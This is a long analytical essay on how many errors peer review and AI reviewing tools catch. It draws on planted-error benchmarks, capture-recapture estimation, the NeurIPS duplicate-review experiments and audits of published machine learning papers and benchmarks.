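Anyone can now have a language model review a preprint for less than a dollar, which makes AI review another form of informal review. It is far easier to study than human review because an experimenter can test a dozen systems on the same planted errors.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert one error into each of a set of papers accepted at the machine learning conference ICML. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted mathematical mistakes, false claims, faulty reasoning and experimental errors in papers from eight fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine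 learning preprints, and also ran the AI reviewers on clean copies to count false alarms.

| Test | Papers | Best single system | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT 5 | 39.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
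| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5, long instructions | 81.1% |

OpenAIReview reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Skepthical retrieves cited papers, checks equations with algebra software and recomputes numbers. Each tool comes from the same university group or team as the test it did well in. Newer models have since replaced several of the models tested, so the ranking matters less than the pattern.

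The low score in the first row comes mostly from how Xi and colleagues chose their errors. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 of them, and a fresh copy of the model threw out most as too easy. It then searched for the remaining errors, and the researchers discarded any it found. Only 5% of the original errors ended up in usable papers. Litvak did something similar on a smaller scale, making harder errors after the models caught nearly all of the first set. Recall therefore depends on the error set as much as on the reviewer, and an experimenter can lower it by filtering further.

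Litvak made the errors harder to catch partly by deleting text. The worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30 errors, and all the systems together caught 93 of the 100. The seven they missed were all omissions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader should then ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, but no system raised this question.

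Running the same model three times found no extra errors, while combining different models raised the number caught from 71 to 91, even without the commercial tools. Nguyen and colleagues went from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models. Littlewood and colleagues' formula for software checks predicts this pattern. Litvak's figures also show why cost per error can mislead. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, cost about $8.77 per error caught, against roughly four cents for GPT-5.5, but adding it to the best model caught more additional errors than adding any other system.

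The number of errors a system found depended most on the model, but instructions often mattered a lot too. Zubeldia and colleagues gave some systems a single sentence asking for a referee report, and others 978 lines on what to check. With the single sentence, three leading models found between 11.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 63.9% (GPT-5.5) of the errors in the machine learning papers. The longer instructions raised those two scores to 51.1% and 81.1%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 on the astrophysics papers. A small open model trained on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews found just 1.7%. Its size may be the whole explanation, but training on reviews evidently didn't teach it to find errors. Xi and colleagues point to evidence that people, too, judge each aspect of a paper less well when they have to judge several at once, as conference referees do.

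We know much less about the systems' precision. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 planted errors. The other 441 or so comments could be real flaws in the original papers, duplicates or nonsense. Litvak did not check them, so precision could be anywhere from about 14% to 100%.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms on clean machine learning papers. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions raised 69 objections to these papers, of which nine (13%) were clearly false. Across the leading systems, 67% of the mathematical objections to the papers were false. The other 87% of GPT-5.5's objections were not necessarily right, because the procedure did not count ambiguous objections as false. It also dropped tentative objections before judging began. The judges were mostly language models, and the one human check covered detections in a single paper.

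Nguyen and colleagues studied the public version of OpenAIReview across 1,100 papers. Users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike and complained mainly of false positives and nitpicking. An author might tolerate these from a private tool, but under a public post, somebody has to answer each objection or leave readers unsure whether it is valid.

None of these four tests gave the same planted errors to human referees, so the models' 71% can't be compared directly with the medical referees' 30%. The medical referees read different papers with different errors, and they were writing an ordinary review with a recommendation.

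### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors tend to clash with the text around them because the experimenter is changing a finished paper, whereas an author who makes a natural mistake usually believes it and writes the rest of the paper to match. Zubeldia and colleagues planted some errors that clash in this way, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. Xi and colleagues let the models that planted their errors alter several passages at once to keep the paper consistent. In a sample of 118 of these errors, human judges accepted 90% of those by one model and 97% of those by the other as genuine scientific errors. These judgments don't show that a scientist would have made the same errors.

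Unlike natural errors, planted errors haven't survived the author's own checks, which suggests that they are easier to find. Filtering out the easy planted errors makes the remaining ones harder to find on average, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The mix of errors matters as well. Overall recall is

*R* = Σ *w*(*t*) × *r*(*t*),

where *w*(*t*) is the share of all errors that are of type *t* and *r*(*t*) is recall for that type. GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 57.8% of the citation errors in machine learning papers, 91.1% of the numerical ones, 91.1% of the mathematical ones and 84.4% of the rest. The experimenters planted equal numbers of each, which gives 81.1%. If 70% of natural errors were misdescribed citations and the other types made up 10% each, the same reviewer would find only 67%. Litvak calls this uncertainty about real errors the most important limitation of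 the psychology test.

Some types of error can't be given a weight because nobody planted them. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questionable interpretation, which lack a clear right answer. If such problems made up half of the material errors in safety papers, a reviewer with 81% recall on the other half could have a true recall anywhere between about 41% and 91%. Planting works only where experimenters can be sure that what they plant is wrong. The argument over whether MIRI's logical obstacles matter for real AI systems could not have been a test item, because no experimenter could have been sure which side was right.

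Deciding whether a reviewer found an error takes judgment, even with an answer key. Xi and colleagues had pairs of machine learning researchers check whether a model's answers had located a known error, and the two researchers disagreed in 11% of cases.

Planting many errors in one paper may also distort the results. The medical papers contained 14 each, and a referee who has found three serious problems can reasonably recommend rejection and stop reading. The recall of about 30% may therefore partly reflect when referees stopped reading. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only four errors in each copy and found that the severity of one error made no measurable difference to whether a system detected the others. But they had no copies with a single error, so they couldn't tell whether the presence of other errors affected detection.

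Medical referees were also checking a well-established kind of study, with dangers such as biased randomization that are covered in textbooks. Safety research has fewer settled methods, and much of it is argument about systems that don't exist yet, which might make its errors harder to find. On the other hand, a machine learning referee can sometimes run the code, while a medical referee can't rerun a clinical trial. The medical results are a good reason to doubt that one referee will catch most of the major errors in a safety paper, but they aren't enough to estimate what percentage the referee will catch.

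The larger gap between these trials and public comments is that the trials assign readers, while potential commenters may never read the paper. A trial therefore measures only what people notice and report once they have agreed to read. For the commenters in the previous section's invented example, a planted-error trial with assigned readers would measure recall as 30%, when it was actually 6%. Godlee and colleagues' average of two weaknesses out of eight likewise covers only the 53% of reviewers who replied. When a reviewer doesn't answer, a journal can invite another, but a forum can't because it doesn't assign reviewers.

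In the Wikipedia experiments, nobody assigned the articles, so the results also reflect what people choose to read. Repeating the experiments with safety research would mean publishing flawed work and waiting to see whether anyone caught the errors, which raises ethical problems. The results might also be misleading, because volunteers choose posts partly by the author's reputation and by how surprising the claim is. A planted paper by an unknown author could go unread even if people closely check the papers they care about.

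## Estimating unfound errors from overlap between reviewers

Ecologists can't count every fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many errors a manuscript contains. Two people review it separately, and an error that both find counts as a recaptured fish. Nobody has to plant errors, so the method can use ordinary reviews of real papers.

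Software engineers came to this method through planted errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting errors in a program to serve as the marked fish. If testers find four of ten planted errors and six natural ones, there were presumably about 15 natural errors. Critics objected that planted errors are easier to find, which would make this estimate too low. In 1973, Basin replaced the planted errors with errors that another tester had found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's first use in software inspection, in which several people read a document to look for defects, to 1992.

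### Two reviewers

Suppose one reviewer finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same. The second reviewer found *m* of the *a* errors that the first had found, so the second reviewer's recall is probably about *m*/*a*. It is also *b*/*N*, where *N* is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

*N* = *ab*/*m*.

If one reviewer finds six errors and the other finds five, with three in common, together they have found eight distinct errors. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so about two errors remain unfound, and the pair's recall is about 80%.

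The formula is biased when the numbers are small, and it breaks down when the reviewers have nothing in common. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Chapman's estimator gives 9.5 here. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six estimators on simulated inspections and recommended Chapman's for pairs of inspectors. Its estimate is still very sensitive to *m*. With two errors in common instead of three, the estimate would be 13, and with four it would be 7.4. An estimate for a single paper is therefore very rough.

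Someone also has to check which reported errors are real before counting them. Two reviewers rarely raise the same false alarm, so false alarms inflate the estimate. If each reviewer in the example had also reported two errors that weren't real, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would be 8 × 7 / 3, or about 19. It can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same error, too. Briand and colleagues used documents with known defects, but two people still had to merge the inspectors' lists, because inspectors could find one defect in different places and describe it differently.

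### Easy and hard errors

The Lincoln–Petersen formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a paper has 20 errors, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each of ten of them and a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten. On average, each reviewer finds nine errors. They share 10 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.1², or 6.5, so the estimated total is 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5. Together they find 11.5 distinct errors, so they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed 8.5.

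In general, if *p* and *q* are the two reviewers' chances of finding a given error, and E is the average over all errors, the estimate comes out near

*N* × E[*p*]E[*q*]/E[*pq*].

The estimate of unfound errors is too low when the same errors are easy for both reviewers to find, which is usually the case. It is too high when the reviewers specialize. If a theorist checks only the proofs and an engineer checks only the code, they will find almost none of the same errors, even if together they find every error.

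El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations show how large the bias can be. Each simulated document had 30 defects, and in one set-up each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. Chapman's estimator gave a median estimate of 22 defects when 20 were easy and 10 were hard, and 14 when 10 were easy and 20 were hard.

Real inspectors produced similar results. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA who had each inspected documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of a given size and compared the estimate from each team's results with the known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no estimator was accurate enough to recommend. ICLR papers get about four reviews each, which barely meets that minimum.

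An estimate of the remaining errors that is probably too low can still be useful. If even this estimate implies that a third of the errors remain, the sponsor of a review should pay for another one. But people should distrust an estimate that implies few errors remain. El-Emam and Laitenberger judged their estimators partly by decisions about whether to inspect a document again, and Chapman's estimator did better than the common practice of never inspecting a document twice.

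The best-known repair is by the statistician Anne Chao. Let *n* be the number of distinct errors found, *f*₁ the number that exactly one reviewer found, and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives Chao's lower bound as

*N* = *n* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

If many errors were found by only one reviewer each, many others were probably not found at all. Four reviewers of the 20-error paper would find about 13.4 distinct errors, and Chao's formula would raise this to about 15.9, which is closer to 20 but still well below it. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the formula severely underestimates the total when some items are much harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues found that it can also greatly overestimate the total when there are few inspectors.

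No formula can count the errors that reviewers have almost no chance of finding, such as the seven planted errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's test. If the paper had ten more of these, *f*₁ and *f*₂ would hardly change. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) shows that estimates of the total are unreliable when many items are almost impossible to catch, and proposes estimating only how many items have more than some minimum chance of being caught. For a safety paper, that would be the number of errors that reviewers like these could plausibly find.

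*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applies a version of Chao's method to peer reviews. Reviewers of a paper raised about five issues each and 27 distinct issues in total, 81% of which came from only one reviewer. The paper estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that further reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise, and that all of a paper's reviewers together raise 31%. These figures don't measure recall of errors, because an issue can also be a request for another experiment or a matter of taste. Idiosyncratic opinions produce many issues that only one reviewer raises, just as hard-to-find errors do.

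### Reviewers who have read each other

All of these formulas also require reviewers to work independently, and people in a comment thread usually don't. Suppose that, of the reviewers who found six and five errors with three in common, the second reads the first one's comment before posting. If the second leaves out the errors already posted, the public record shows six errors and two errors with none in common, and Chapman's estimate is 20. If the second instead checks and endorses all six and adds the two new ones, the record shows six and eight with six in common. The estimate is then eight, which implies that nothing is left to find. The paper and the eight known errors are the same in both cases, so the estimates differ only because of whether the second reviewer repeats the errors already posted.

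Chao's formula can't fix this. It is undefined for the thread without repetition, where *f*₂ is zero, and it gives 8.3 for the thread with endorsements.

Even conference reviewers may be becoming less independent. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems raised in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap was the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR it rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated text overlapped more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper, by 4.5 percentage points over those two years. AI use may not be the whole explanation, because overlap between unflagged reviews rose too. (The detector also flags many reviews that a person wrote and a model merely polished, and it can miss AI use.)

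The average ICLR review raised 7.2 problems for 2026 and 7.3 for 2027, while the average number shared by a pair of reviews rose from 0.61 to 1.10. Reviewers are much more likely to have started repeating one another than papers are to have had far fewer problems. A naive estimate that puts these averages into the Lincoln–Petersen formula would instead suggest that the typical paper went from about 85 problems to 49 in one year.

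### What more reviewers add

If three referees worked independently, each with the 29% recall measured at the *British Medical Journal*, they would together catch about 64% of the errors, assuming all were equally hard to find. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same ones. For example, if half of the errors escaped every referee and each referee found 58% of the other half, the three would catch only 46%. An estimate based on overlap would leave out the errors that every referee misses. If the paper had 100 errors, two of these referees would find 29 each and share about 17, which gives an estimate of about 50 errors instead of 100.

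In Gusev's data, the gain from an extra reviewer shrinks. A third ICLR review added 6.12 new problems to the other two for 2026 and 5.46 for 2027. AI reviewers may overlap more than human reviewers do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of cancer research papers, language models tended to name the same limitations as one another, while experts generally named different ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) likewise reports that a second or third AI reviewer often adds little.

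This seems to conflict with Litvak's test, where different models pooled together caught many more planted errors. Both results could be true, since models might agree on a paper's most obvious weaknesses but notice different small inconsistencies. Either way, the number of reviewers poorly predicts how many errors a panel will catch.

### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees to find out how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it.

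In 2014, the conference's program chairs randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups, which reviewed the chosen papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 version, in which the organizers duplicated 10% of submissions, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split those reviewers at random between the copies. The committees didn't know that a second copy existed.

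| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two years, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that decisions had become noisier.

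A split decision doesn't show that either committee missed an error, though people often cite these results as proof that peer review doesn't work. Two committees can find the same flaws and disagree about whether the idea is interesting enough to make up for them. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in 2014 scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. In 2021 the organizers asked the senior committee members about the split decisions and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. The members said in 48% of responses that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement, and in only 7% that the other committee had been right.

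Agreement doesn't show that the committees caught the errors, either. Both may have missed the same broken proof in some of the 99 papers they accepted, and they may have rejected others for different mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they chose papers by counting references.

Beygelzimer and colleagues say that some of the splits arose because one committee found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method, but they don't give a number. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw. They make up about 2% of the split decisions, but that figure leaves out lesser errors and any that both committees missed.

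In the same experiment, one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives an estimate of about 169 papers with ethical problems. But Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the low overlap to reviewers' uncertainty about what to flag, and if they are right, the estimate mostly reflects that uncertainty.

### Which safety records would work

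Estimating unfound errors in a safety paper requires at least two reviews of the same version, by people who had not seen each other's work. Initial conference reviews usually qualify, but final ones may not, because reviewers can revise them after discussing the paper. The papers that NeurIPS assigned to two committees in 2021 are especially promising. The committees wrote their reviews separately, and both sets are public for the roughly 300 papers that were accepted. Someone could pick out the safety papers, have independent judges rule on each alleged error, and compare the committees. The sample would mostly lack rejected papers, where many of the worst errors presumably are. Separately written commissioned reviews would also work, possibly including the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers, as long as the reviewers looked for errors and didn't just rate the work's importance.

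Comparing individual commenters in a thread doesn't work, because later commenters can see the earlier comments, the author may correct the post halfway through, and nobody knows how many people read it carefully and found nothing. But the whole thread could count as one reviewer if somebody asked a person who had not read the comments to review the original post. If that person found five real errors and the thread had already raised three of them, the thread's estimated recall would be about 60%. Its true recall would probably be lower, since the errors that a second reader finds tend to be the easy ones. Nobody appears to have tried this with an AI safety post.

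## Audits of papers that had passed refereeing

If referees left few errors behind, informal reviewers would have little to find in published papers. Rechecking papers that a conference or journal has accepted is one way to learn how many errors remain. Nobody seems to have done this for a sample of AI safety papers, but there is one large audit of machine learning papers in general, and in a few well-known cases outsiders have re-examined a single piece of work in detail.

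### An AI audit of 2,500 papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid proofs and numbers in the text that contradict a table. A second copy of the model tried to filter out false alarms and marked the mistakes that looked substantive. The check did not cover novelty, writing or the design of experiments.

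The checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper from 2021 and 5.9 per paper from 2025. Across all three venues, it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers. To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83.2%). False alarms typically came from unusual notation or software misreading the PDF. In one case, the software dropped a square root, and the checker reported the formula as wrong. To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

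These figures allow a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes. If the checker flags *F* mistakes per paper and has precision *P*, then *F* × *P* of them are real. If its recall is *R*, those real mistakes are a share *R* of the total, so

*N* = *F* × *P* / *R*.

For NeurIPS papers from 2025, this gives 5.9 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 8.2 objective mistakes per paper.

This estimate assumes that the precision and recall from two small tests hold for ordinary NeurIPS papers, and there are reasons to doubt both. Precision was measured on 316 flagged mistakes from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported a substantive mistake, and the study's own authors judged them. Some of the same authors measured recall using errors they had made up for papers they had co-written, and natural errors may be easier or harder to find. The estimate would be 12.3 if recall on natural errors were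 40%, and 5.2 if recall were 80% and precision in ordinary papers were 70%.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The human judges called 86 of the 263 (about a third) substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. This standard is looser than the one for a material error, because a mistake can confuse a reader without changing any conclusion. The papers were chosen for having a substantive mistake, so the share in ordinary papers is probably lower. The checker had marked 76 of the 263 as substantive, and the judges agreed on 62 of those.

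Some of the substantive mistakes were serious. An ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control compared a policy that always takes one particular action with a policy that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof used the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which does not exist in this case. The error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. It was in an appendix, which a referee short of time might not have read.

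The rise from 3.8 to 5.9 is harder to interpret. Longer appendices explain at most part of it, because Bianchi and colleagues still found an increase when they checked only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. But they did not measure precision and recall separately for each year, so some of the increase could reflect a change in the checker's accuracy on newer papers. If the increase is real, authors may be submitting papers with more mistakes, referees may be catching fewer, or both.

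### What referees change

The most direct evidence on how refereeing changes manuscripts comes from medicine. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (2014), published in the *British Medical Journal*, compared manuscripts before and after review for 93 trial reports that appeared in 2012. The journals used open peer review, so the researchers could also read what the referees had asked for.

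Referees requested relatively few changes. Most of the requests helped, including 27 to add or clarify details of randomization and blinding and 27 to tone down conclusions that went beyond the results. But referees missed important gaps. For example, 54% of the trial reports did not describe how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments. Without concealment, the people enrolling patients could steer them into one group or the other.

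Some requests made the papers worse. In 15 cases, referees asked for analyses that the researchers had not planned. The more analyses people try, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance, which is why researchers plan a trial's analyses in advance. Machine learning referees often ask for extra experiments too, but nobody appears to have counted how often this leads to misleading results.

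Reminding referees what to look for may not help much. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* describes two randomized trials in which some referees had to check whether manuscripts reported certain standard items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. Referees may have been too busy to follow the instructions, or authors may have ignored the gaps that referees pointed out. A journal would need to know which happened, because better referees would solve only the first problem.

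### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues used more than 400 training runs to work out how developers should divide a fixed computing budget between the two (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, March 2022). They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. The conference version, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS.

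They had estimated the best division in three ways. The third was to fit the formula

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. According to this formula, the best model size grows in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent *a* = β/(α + β). The paper gave a confidence interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455.

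About two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), from the research group Epoch AI, pointed out in *Chinchilla Scaling* that this interval was far too narrow. Their own was about 50 times as wide. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so one as narrow as the original would take about 50², or 2,500, times as much data, or some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The fitted formula also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla itself had used 20, in line with the other two methods.

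(The replication has a slip of its own. It prints the required number of runs as 240 × 2,116 = 600,000, but that product is about 508,000. The multiplier should have been 2,500, and nothing in the argument changes. This is the kind of minor mistake that makes up most of Bianchi and colleagues' count.)

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the paper's figures. Their new fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, which agreed with the other methods. The original authors then confirmed the cause, which was that they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made their fitting software stop before it reached the best answer.

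Whether the error mattered depends on which part of the paper someone used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and also found an interval more than forty times as wide as the published one, but the original paper's main finding, that model size and training text should grow together, still held. The error did not affect developers who followed that rule, but a developer who took the token ratio from the fitted formula would have trained a much smaller model on much more text than was optimal. Theorists trying to explain the exponents were working from the wrong numbers.

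If the NeurIPS submission contained the same figures as the preprint, its referees could have seen signs of the error. A referee who knew introductory statistics could have suspected that the interval was too narrow for a few hundred runs, and a little algebra would have shown that the formula disagreed with the other two methods. Finding the cause would have required the authors' code, and most referees, with several papers to review, would not reconstruct the data from a figure.

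### Discovering latent knowledge

A language model may output a falsehood even when it has the correct information, for instance because it learned to imitate people who make mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method that tries to read the answer to a yes-or-no question from the model's internal activations, without needing correct answers to learn from. ICLR accepted the paper for its 2023 conference. Such a method would be valuable for safety because it might reveal when a model is being dishonest.

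The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then trains a probe, a simple function that turns the model's activations for each version into a probability. Call these *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The training minimizes

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

summed over all the questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when the probe is confident. The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would fit this pattern.

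A year after the preprint, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize the loss perfectly. For example, suppose a probe sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and does the reverse for the others. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe gets a perfect score even though its output depends only on the number of letters in the question.

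The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. To test whether it would, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews. Without the added words, the method was good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, as in the original paper. With them, its accuracy fell to chance, and in many runs the probe instead detected perfectly which word had been added. When the researchers inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to predict Alice's opinion.

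Referees could have worked out the proof from the original paper, because it printed the formula and the argument takes two lines of algebra. They could also have noticed in its results that a much simpler technique was 97–98% as effective, which Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing out earlier in 2023. This suggested that the elaborate formula contributed little to the method's performance. The banana experiment, however, required new runs on a language model.

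This paper less clearly contained an error than Chinchilla did. The original accuracy figures stand, and a method can be useful without a guarantee that it will always find knowledge. But the explanation of why the method worked failed, which removed the reason to trust it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Answering such questions is the method's most important use for safety, so the problem was material for someone planning to rely on it.

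### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, mostly from academic experts, meant to measure how close AI is to the frontier of human knowledge. The organizers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, recruited experts to review the questions in two rounds, a job similar to that of journal referees. After releasing the benchmark in January 2025, the organizers offered a bounty for reports of errors and had students audit questions.

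Within eight months of the release of Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, had checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own software. It found that published literature contradicts the answers to about 29% of them, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson and that it is probably a solid.

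The reviewers could have seen many of these problems, because they had the question, the answer and the author's reasoning in front of them. But their instructions did not require them to verify the reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes. The submission rules also favored questions with wrong official answers, because a question qualified only if leading AI models got it wrong, and a model that answered such a question correctly would appear to fail.

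This effect can be strong. Suppose, as an invented example, that people submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. The models appear to fail 45 of those 50 and really do fail 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 questions that qualify, 45 have wrong answers, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 32% before any reviewer sees a question.

Phan and colleagues responded by reviewing the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse had used a rule close to the second one, so more than half of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may come from the rule for deciding what counts as an error. Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole benchmark, and they started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

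Later audits found more problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions and could certify only 668 without changes. They revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The defects they looked for include faulty notation as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Still, the revisions raised the average accuracy of eight leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points, which makes the errors material for anyone quoting a score. (The team works at Alibaba, which develops models that people test on this benchmark.)

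In physics, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which a grader had rejected a model's answer. It attributed 86 of the rejections to the benchmark, four to the grader and only eight to the model. The sample consists of apparent failures, where wrong official answers are concentrated, so the 88% rate doesn't apply to all the physics questions. But those 86 alone are more than a third of the benchmark's 230 physics questions. The same study found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another expert-written benchmark, on condensed matter physics, so Humanity's Last Exam is not unusually error-prone.

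### The errors that referees removed

An audit of accepted papers counts only the errors that remain, so it can't measure how many errors refereeing removed. Even if the estimate of 8.2 mistakes per NeurIPS paper is exactly right, the average accepted paper could have been submitted with 16.4 mistakes, if referees prompted authors to fix half of them, or with 9.1, if referees prompted them to fix a tenth.

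Referees also keep errors out by rejecting papers. Imagine a conference that accepts 25 of 100 submissions, with eight mistakes in each accepted paper. The 75 rejected papers might also have eight mistakes each, in which case the referees did nothing to select for correctness, or they might have 20 each. Nobody can tell without auditing the rejected papers as well. (Even then, rejection may only move the errors, since authors often submit the same manuscript elsewhere.)

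The three cases also don't prove that reviewers missed the problems. A referee may have noticed the narrow interval in the Chinchilla paper but recommended acceptance because the main result was important enough. Authors also revise their papers after review, and may have introduced some of the published mistakes then.

Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, so someone could run it on the submitted and final versions of the same papers, and on rejected papers. This would show how many errors disappear between submission and publication, but some of those are errors that authors would have fixed without being asked or that preprint readers pointed out. Measuring the referees' contribution separately would take a randomized trial, which *The present and future of peer review* calls the most demanding design, partly because consent and participation are hard to get.

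## What comment counts and author surveys show

Referees leave many errors in published papers, but public review can catch them only if people read the papers and post comments. Researchers have counted how often readers comment, mostly in biology and medicine.

### How often readers comment

Wakeling, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *“No comment”?*, counted the comments on all 206,996 articles that seven journals from the nonprofit publisher PLOS had published since 2003. Depending on the journal, between 4% and 22% of articles had at least one comment. Those figures include comments by PLOS, most of which were links to media coverage or notices of corrections. When all of PLOS's comments are excluded, the range is 3.9% to 10.3%, and 5.2% of articles across the seven journals had a comment.

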